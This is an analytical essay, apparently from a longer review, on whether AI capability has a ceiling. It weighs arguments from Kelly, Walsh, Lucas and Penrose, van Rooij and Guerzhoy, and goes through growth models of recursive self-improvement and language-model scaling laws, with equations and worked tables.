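Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *WIRED*, objects to ranking minds. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and that no single scale covers them all. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly adds that engineers cannot maximise every quality at once, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He also argues that each kind of thinking must have a limit, because every physical quantity, including temperature and speed, has one. He then asks why humans could not already have reached that limit.

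The question does not fit Kelly's premises. If minds cannot be ranked on a scale, humans cannot be at the top of one, and saying that machines will stop at the human level makes no more sense than saying they will pass it. If the question is about separate kinds of thinking, Kelly already grants that calculators beat us at arithmetic and search engines at memory, so humans are not the limit there. A finite limit can also be very distant. The speed of light, for example, is about 25 million times a sprinter's top speed.

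His more serious claim is about trade-offs. He predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do, just as no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a trade-off limits what a builder can get from a fixed budget, and a data centre can run many specialised programs and send each problem to the right one. If such a collection is at least as good as a person at every task and better at some, it is better overall however we weight the tasks, so we can compare the two without a single scale.

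Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend the stronger part of Kelly's view. They argue that any formula for reducing a mind's abilities to one number has equally plausible rivals that give very different numbers. They expect AI to show "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same subject. If they are right, a foolish mistake that no person would make is poor evidence that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and a high IQ score is poor evidence that it has broad ability. This would make a ceiling harder to recognise, though it doesn't imply that there is one.

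In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives six arguments against a "singularity", which he defines as exponential growth in machine intelligence that quickly leaves people far behind. Several of these arguments bear on how intelligent machines could become, although Walsh does not argue for a ceiling at the human level and predicts superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

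One argument is that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. But the value of speed depends on what a mind can already do, and a faster mathematician does get through more mathematics. Another argument is that an AI could improve itself forever without getting far, because each gain could be smaller than the last. If its intelligence starts at 1 and grows by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, it never reaches 2. But if the gains shrink more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they add up without limit. Diminishing returns can therefore mean a low ceiling or none, depending on how quickly the gains shrink.

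Walsh also suggests that complex systems may have limits nobody can derive from physics. He cites Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain at most 100 to 250 stable relationships. However, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar got this figure from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. If brain size does limit group size, a bigger brain could manage a bigger group. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is at or near the limit, and little reason to think the limit must be far above us.

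In "The Singularity May Never Be Near", Toby Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own learning, and he rates this argument among the strongest. When he wrote, better speech recognition had not improved the learning algorithms behind it. The distinction is less clear now that AI systems have found faster methods for the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on.

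### The mathematician who sees what the machine cannot

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly those truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish.
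2. Some set of axioms, F, then yields everything the machine can prove.
3. If F is consistent, Gödel's method produces a true statement, G, that F cannot prove.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Most critics attack step 4. The mathematician can show only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To show that G is true outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F would have to cover everything a human mathematician could ever establish, and nobody could be sure that such a system contained no contradiction. Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on a handful of axioms he thought sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

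Yudkowsky mentions the stock reply to Gödelian arguments against AI, which is to ask why they don't also rule out human intelligence. Lucas and Penrose answer that the mind is not a computation, and Penrose looks to undiscovered physics in the brain. No one has found a brain process that a computer could not in principle simulate, and if someone did, engineers could try to build it into a machine. The ability Lucas and Penrose claim for humans would also matter little in practice, because mathematicians nearly always prove theorems from standard axioms, and a machine could surpass them at that without going beyond those axioms.

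### A proof about learning from people

A more recent argument concerns the way engineers build AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that no one can produce human-like cognition by machine learning in a practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation $s$ and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Dr. Ingenia wants a program $A$, no larger than some fixed size, that acts like a person slightly more often than chance would:

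$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in H_s\right] - \frac{|H_s|}{|R|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

$R$ is the set of all possible responses, $H_s$ is the set of responses a person might give in a randomly drawn situation $s$, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. If a person might give two of eight possible responses, a random guess has a 25% chance of being one of them. The program has to beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than a fixed power of $1/n$. The learning method needs only a small probability of finding such a program.

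The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be hard:

1. The puzzle supplies examples with yes-or-no labels. It comes with a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than coin-flipping. The task is to tell which.
2. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this kind of problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP.
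3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and human responses.
4. She could then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts failed, almost certainly none does.
5. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which nearly all computer scientists believe to be impossible, though nobody has proved it.

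Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like only until researchers test it carefully.

The dispute is about the assumption that the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Step 3 needs this assumption because the puzzle's examples have nothing to do with people. Without it, a method that learned human behaviour well might still fail on the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this assumption as the central flaw. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance), whereas an arbitrary distribution could take its labels from a cryptographic function designed to be as unpredictable as possible.

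Guerzhoy shows that ignoring the difference leads to false conclusions. The proof works just as well if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. It would then imply that no one can train a program to classify those photographs, which a neural network did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

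Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence, that human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases because people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper. The learning problem may become easier if the data include what people write down along the way, and may become as artificial as predicting an encrypted message without the key if the data leave it out. Van Rooij and colleagues also stress that language and reasoning apply to an unlimited range of situations, but an unlimited range can still have a simple structure, as when one short rule for addition covers infinitely many cases.

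Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he accepts that someone might yet prove that its actual structure makes it unlearnable. Even that proof would limit only how closely machines can resemble people. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without learning to play like one.

### If human minds are already universal

The opposite argument is that the human brain is already general. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk reject the claim that humans are specialised, and hold that the brain, like a Turing machine, can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. The physicist David Deutsch has long defended a similar view of people as "universal explainers". If they are right, a machine could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could in principle understand any idea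 it had.

A computation that a person could do in principle may take far too long in practice. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person working through them by hand, at one a second, would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word, and would understand it no better afterward. Kelly argues more generally that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time. Goldfeder and colleagues add that our finite memory and attention limit us to a tiny part of what is computable, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

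Chollet has argued that tools such as notebooks and databases already give people most of a computer's advantage in memory. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves them all. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts can affect one another. Biologists with supercomputers tried for decades to predict protein structures before DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely succeeded. Chollet could count AlphaFold as another human tool, since people built it, but its users cannot follow how it reaches its predictions.

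Even if machines surpassed people only in speed and memory, they could still achieve far more. A machine that thought exactly like a good researcher, but a thousand times faster, would do ten years of thinking in under four days. It would make less than ten years of progress in that time, because experiments would take as long as ever. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed up their field about fiftyfold. Tens of thousands of copies of such a machine could plausibly meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence without having any thought that a person could not eventually have had.

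### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why they think AI is unlikely to reach a plateau at or near the human level, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. They list several advantages of digital minds, all of which increase with computing power:

- Current language models can read several books in seconds, and with suitable sensors and machinery AI systems could also perceive and act very quickly.
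- More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- Working memory can grow far beyond a person's, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- A copy of an AI system includes everything the original has learned, so one trained specialist can become thousands. Its owners can also pause it, back it up or move it to better hardware.
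- Copies can share experience directly. If they are similar enough, they can exchange the numerical adjustments that training makes, whereas people have to put what they know into words.

A 1999 chess match suggests how much the ability to combine thoughts could matter. Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who played together online, guided by four strong players. Yudkowsky blames the crowd's defeat on the slowness of human speech, which keeps people from combining their thoughts. Copies of an AI system could combine theirs much better. But they would all have the same blind spots, so a thousand copies would not give a thousand independent opinions.

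Walsh's example of the fast-thinking dog applies here too, since speed and copying multiply the abilities a system already has but may not give it new ones. The case against a human-level plateau is therefore strongest for skills at which a single system already performs almost as well as a good specialist.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible disadvantage for machines, raised by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence thinks people have to build compact, abstract models of the world and of each other because they can say or read only a little at a time. A machine that can take in everything might never need such abstractions and so never form them. Machines seem to pick up some of our abstractions from training on human writing, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

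### The arguments after 2026

Several of these arguments date from a time when the best AI systems played board games and labelled pictures. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements from 2026, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time. AI systems also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them.

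These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that humans might be at the maximum, at least in mathematics, where the whole profession had failed for years to solve some of the problems. They also count against Chollet's conclusion that a machine could do little more than a smart person. They fit his premise about culture better, because the systems learned from an enormous store of human mathematics and code. The systems might not have got far without it, just as a mathematician could not.

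The objection to AlphaGo Zero also applies, less strongly, to formal mathematics and programming. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and programmers can run code to see whether it works, so a learning system gets fast and reliable feedback in both fields. Success in them is weaker evidence about work such as diplomacy, where a decision's results may take years to appear and people may still disagree about what caused them.

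An AI system that proves a new theorem does not refute the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because proving a new theorem is not imitating human behaviour. But it does weaken their practical conclusions. They applied the decoy argument to problem-solving and reasoning as well as to whole minds, and expected that no amount of improvement would bring learned systems close to human performance in these areas. The systems of 2026 may still reason quite unlike people, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict, but they have solved problems that people could not.

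## Models of AI that improves itself

Several of the problems that AI systems solved in 2026 came from computer science, the field that produces better AI. If machines take over more of that research, each generation could help build a more capable one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement and use growth equations to study whether it would speed up, slow down or run into a ceiling.

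The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in an argument with four steps:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

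The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that automating AI research could set off such an explosion, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

Step 3 would fail if there were a ceiling. Steps 1 and 2 imply only that the machine designs better machines than people do. If it is already at the ceiling, it cannot design a machine better than itself, even though it is the best designer in the world.

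The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in 2010 with a "proportionality thesis". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes him as claiming that greater intelligence will "always" bring a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 73rd machine would be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the original designers. The argument depends on the word "always", because a ceiling at seven times the designers' level would end the series after 20 machines.

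Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that this is one point at the very start of the curve, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Turing's gift for design was not the same as intelligence, since more intelligent people did not invent the computer. Both replies seem right, so the thesis remains an assumption about how returns behave over many generations.

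### One equation, several futures

Let $A$ stand for an AI system's capability. The simplest assumption about feedback is that doubling $A$ always multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, whatever the starting level. Only a power of $A$ behaves like that, so the rate of growth is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ describes how much today's capability helps with the next improvement. Each doubling of capability requires twice as large a gain as the one before, and capability grows $2^r$ times as fast, so the doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long.

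- If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is a straight line at $r = 0$ and slower than that when $r$ is negative.
- If $r$ equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
- If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

Every system in the table starts with a capability of 1, and $k$ is set to 0.1 a year, so each initially grows at 10% a year.

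| $r$ | After 5 years | After 9.9 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1.56 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 100 | no value |

The last cell has no value because the solution for $r = 2$ breaks down after ten years. Starting from a level $A_0$, the steps are:

1. Put capability on one side and time on the other: $dA/A^2 = k\,dt$.
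2. Add up both sides from the start to time $t$: $1/A_0 - 1/A = kt$.
3. Solve for capability: $A = A_0/(1 - kA_0t)$.
4. The denominator reaches zero, and capability goes to infinity, at $t^* = 1/(kA_0)$.

With the table's numbers, $t^*$ is 10 years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and all the doublings together take 10.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The vertical line marks a date by which some factor missing from the equation must end the trend. This happened with world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to it and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. On that day a little over 8 billion people were alive. Population growth had in fact been accelerating, but birth rates fell long before that date.

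No value of $r$ produces a ceiling. Even at $r = -1$, where each doubling takes four times as long as the last, capability eventually passes any level. Ord calls this a by-product of the power law, in which returns diminish by the same proportion at every scale, so diminishing returns alone can never stop growth. Anyone who uses this equation therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that there is no ceiling.

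### Crowding and fishing out

Economists calculate $r$ from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their basic productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, captures crowding, which economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so if $\lambda$ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only about 1.4 times as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ captures "fishing out", in which people make the easy discoveries first and leave the harder ones. If $\beta$ is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth of technology falls as technology advances.

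Suppose AI systems now do all the research. If $A$ measures how much work an AI system gets out of each unit of computing power, and $C$ is the total computing power, the number of researchers is effectively $L = CA$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$ as long as computing power stays constant. Progress accelerates towards a vertical line if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means that the growing supply of researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.3 gives $r = 1.2$, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. A $\beta$ of 0.7 gives $r = 0.8$, and each doubling takes 15% more.

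Ord points out that this equation really describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Because $A$ measures efficiency, its growth lets the same computing power run more and more researchers, who need not be any more intelligent. A ceiling on intelligence would not stop this, but a limit on efficiency would. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

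Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate efficiency from capability. In their basic model, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by $a$%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by $b$%. The loop accelerates without any extra people or computing power if

$$(1-\beta) + ab > 1$$

If $\beta$ is 0.7, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1, for example, the left side is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because machines could take over all of AI research and still make slower and slower progress if the research got harder quickly enough.

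Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the loop. They calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual effect since the launch of coding agents at about 9% and rising. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a research note published by METR (2026).

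The economists also show how a local ceiling can end an acceleration. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that step falls to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. A program that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can also improve only twofold. AI research might then advance in "growth spurts", each lasting until one component has little room left to improve. An acceleration could also stay narrow if AI systems got much better at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to improve at most other work.

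### How short the loop can get

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, although a real improvement loop takes time. Developers have to find a better method, train a system with it and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next round. Ord's main result is that whether capability can approach infinity at a definite date depends on how long this loop takes.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes them two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This result depends on how quickly the steps shorten. Adding a fixed amount of speed at each step, on the same schedule, would also reach infinity within four years. If the steps shortened more slowly, taking 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year,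 1/2 of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit, and speed would not become infinite by any date.

If each loop of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains, because only finitely many loops will have finished by then. Growth can still be much faster than exponential. Suppose capability starts at 2 and is squared every month. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after a year it has more than 1,200 digits.

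Ord found a smaller gap in the continuous equations. If growth is proportional to $A \log A$, capability takes the same time to go from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but capability never becomes infinite. Growth might follow this equation if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the community grew. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most associated with the word "singularity", preferred this equation for that reason.

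Ord considers it very unlikely that loop times can approach zero. Some loops last only seconds, as when a system rewrites the software that gives it tools and instructions, but such a loop probably runs out of improvements soon if the model underneath stays the same. With a floor on loop time, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Suppose each loop adds 10%:

1. With people doing the research, a loop takes a year and capability grows 10% a year.
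2. As AI takes over, the loop shortens. Growth is faster than exponential in this phase, because the growth rate itself is rising.
3. The loop reaches its floor, say a month. Capability now grows about 214% a year, but that rate no longer rises.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, growth slows and a plateau follows.

The floor on loop time explains only the change from phase 2 to phase 3. Phase 4 requires a ceiling, which Ord adds separately. The ceiling could be some form of perfection, or the system's own size and complexity could limit it well before that.

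*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which each gain leads to further gains after a fixed delay. If a gain leads to further gains twice as large after six months, its effect can at most double every six months, no matter how much computing power or staff a company adds. Neither result rules out fast progress. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speedup, without any explosion, would fit a decade of AI research into each year.

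### The sceptics' case

Thorstad disputes a bolder claim than Good's, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim that extreme needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts such growth, though a prediction of a tenfold speedup needs less evidence.

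Thorstad's best-documented objection is that ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won more than 40 approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems being studied, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove it.

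The economists' model already includes this effect as $\beta$. The reply is that the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Chips kept improving on schedule because companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold, and over the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If chips had been doing the research, as in Solomonoff's example, the extra labour would have far exceeded what was needed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts something similar for AI, because soon after AI can automate the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Crowding would waste some of that labour, and more researchers would not speed up factory construction, so the reply shows that acceleration is possible, not that it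 is likely.

Thorstad also objects that there are bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This limits how fast capability rises, but not how high. He lists physical constraints too, such as circuits that overheat and transistors only about ten atoms wide. These imply a ceiling, but only for silicon chips. The METR note reviews possible bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments. It concludes that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

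Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chess example is weak, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also asked for a plausible measure that does grow exponentially, and METR's time horizon now does, although it covers a narrow range of tasks. But Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts machines a thousand times more intelligent than people must say which measure they are using.

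Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, bases his scepticism on recent data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability adds less speed, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

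Naam's chart cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their estimate of 9%, against a threshold of 15%, implies that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach it. People can use the same model and get such different answers, so the inputs are too uncertain to settle the matter. Naam calls for better data and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

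The claim that progress has not accelerated now looks doubtful, because METR's November assessment of Anthropic found an acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, agree that progress has accelerated. But they also agree with Naam that returns are diminishing, because each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that AI will remain stuck on short tasks. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers can check the answers. AI research has such checks too, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is finding a measure that a system cannot game. Patel answers that general tests exist, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar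 video game. He adds that researchers have improved training data mainly by filtering it and generating more, which takes no expertise outside AI.

Patel's comparison is some evidence that AI will become good at this research, but weaker evidence about how fast the research will go. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, while a full-scale test of a new training method can take months. Ord's minimum loop time would apply even to a brilliant automated researcher.

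### Where the ceiling enters

Nearly everything that Thorstad and Naam say concerns how fast capability will rise. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and his argument is compatible with a high ceiling or none. To study a ceiling, a modeller has to write one into the equation. The usual way is the logistic equation, in which growth fades as capability nears a maximum $K$:

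$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

With $k$ at 0.5 a year and a starting level of 1, the initial growth rate is 45% a year if the ceiling is 10 and 49.95% if it is 1,000. The second ceiling is a hundred times higher, but the initial growth rate is only about a tenth higher. An observer would not know $k$ either. If $k$ were 0.45045 with the higher ceiling and still 0.5 with the lower one, growth would start at 45% a year in both cases, as the last column shows.

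| Year | Ceiling 10, $k$ = 0.5 | Ceiling 1,000, $k$ = 0.5 | Ceiling 1,000, $k$ = 0.45045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 129 | 83 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 957 | 891 |

After one year, the first and last columns differ by about 1%, which is too little for any current test of AI to detect. The gap is obvious by the fourth year, but by then the system with the low ceiling is almost halfway to its ceiling. Early data are even less useful for telling high ceilings apart, because the initial growth rates for ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 differ by 0.1%.

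A slowdown would not prove that a ceiling exists, either. In the first column, growth falls from 45% a year at the start to about 27% when capability reaches 4.5. The power law with $r$ at about 0.67 gives the same growth rates at those two levels, but its capability passes 60 by year 20 and keeps rising without limit. Ord makes a similar point about explosions. We can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical line from measurements over a limited range unless we already know the form of the equation.

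Burtsev's simulations show how much a forecast depends on the ceiling the modeller chooses. He sets the limit of the current research approach at 1 and, for illustration, places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With the strongest feedback he tries, they arrive after 4.5 and 4.95 years. Capability approaches the same limit in both cases, and self-amplification always dies out before capability reaches it, because he fixed the limit in advance. Burtsev warns against reading this as evidence of a final ceiling, since a new kind of architecture could raise the limit and start another period of rapid growth.

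Models like these can show that an intelligence explosion is compatible with a ceiling, and they can be used to calculate how long an explosion would last for a given ceiling. They cannot determine the ceiling's height, which has to be estimated from physics, the record of real systems or the study of particular tasks.

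## What the record of trained models shows

The best-known formula that researchers have fitted to language models' results contains a constant that looks like a ceiling, because it limits how well any model can predict text.

### The constant in a scaling law

Before training a language model, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives "chocolate" some probability, say 10%. The negative natural logarithm of 10% is 2.3. The average of such numbers over all $n$ tokens of a text is the model's log-perplexity, which engineers also call its loss:

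$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a score of 0 would require a probability of 1 for every such token.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that log-perplexity falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training data or the computing power they spend on it. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a constant term:

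$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data.
- $A$ and $B$ set how much error comes from a model's limited size and from its limited data.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly more parameters and more data remove that error.
- $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data.

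The team's fit gave $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28. These values describe one family of models and one collection of text from years ago, so they can't be used to predict the performance of current systems, but they show how the formula behaves. Each row of the table has ten times as many parameters and tokens as the row above, which takes about 100 times as much computation.

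| Parameters | Training tokens | Error that scale could still remove | Predicted log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 14 billion | 0.99 | 2.68 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 |

Every hundredfold increase in computing power halves the removable error, so the gains keep shrinking and the total error never falls below 1.69. Anyone who treated log-perplexity as a measure of intelligence would conclude that returns were diminishing towards a ceiling.

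But $E$ is the irreducible error of predicting text, and it depends on the text. The best possible score on a record of fair coin flips is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however intelligent the predictor is. Ordinary writing is full of choices that are nearly as arbitrary. For example, nobody can tell from the start of a diary entry which of two cousins came to dinner.

Getting close to $E$ could also take far more intelligence than the writers had. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. For example, an author can multiply two large prime numbers, print the product and list the two primes after it. A model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict what comes next. In a scientific paper, the results follow the methods, so a good predictor would have to work out from the methods how the experiment went.

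Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide changes in the few that matter most. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of a proof, and a better model raises its probability from 1% to 99%. Log-perplexity falls by less than 0.005. Lower log-perplexity also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose one model always gives the right token a 51% chance, so its first choice is always right and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another gives the right token 99% nine times out of ten, but 10% the tenth time, when it ranks a wrong token first. The second model's log-perplexity is much better, at 0.24, even though its first choice is wrong a tenth of the time.

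The constant is also hard to estimate. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI recovered most of DeepMind's data from a published chart, refitted the formula and got a constant of 1.82 instead of 1.69. This lowers the estimated removable error for the 70-billion-parameter model from 0.25 to 0.16. The fitted constant may also include errors that this type of model would make at any size but that a different design might avoid.

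### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the kind of measurements that companies had mostly kept secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare log-perplexities and use them in shared safety standards. His figures are for base models, which have learned to predict text (pre-training) but haven't had the later training that turns them into useful assistants. The test text is computer code that OpenAI held back from training.

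overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each one into a typical probability for the correct next token, using $e^{-L}$.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
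| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences apply to every token, so they add up even though each looks small. Because a good predictor is also a good compressor, GPT-4 could in principle compress a thousand tokens of this code to about 1,313 bits, and the model at 0.76 could compress them to about 1,096.

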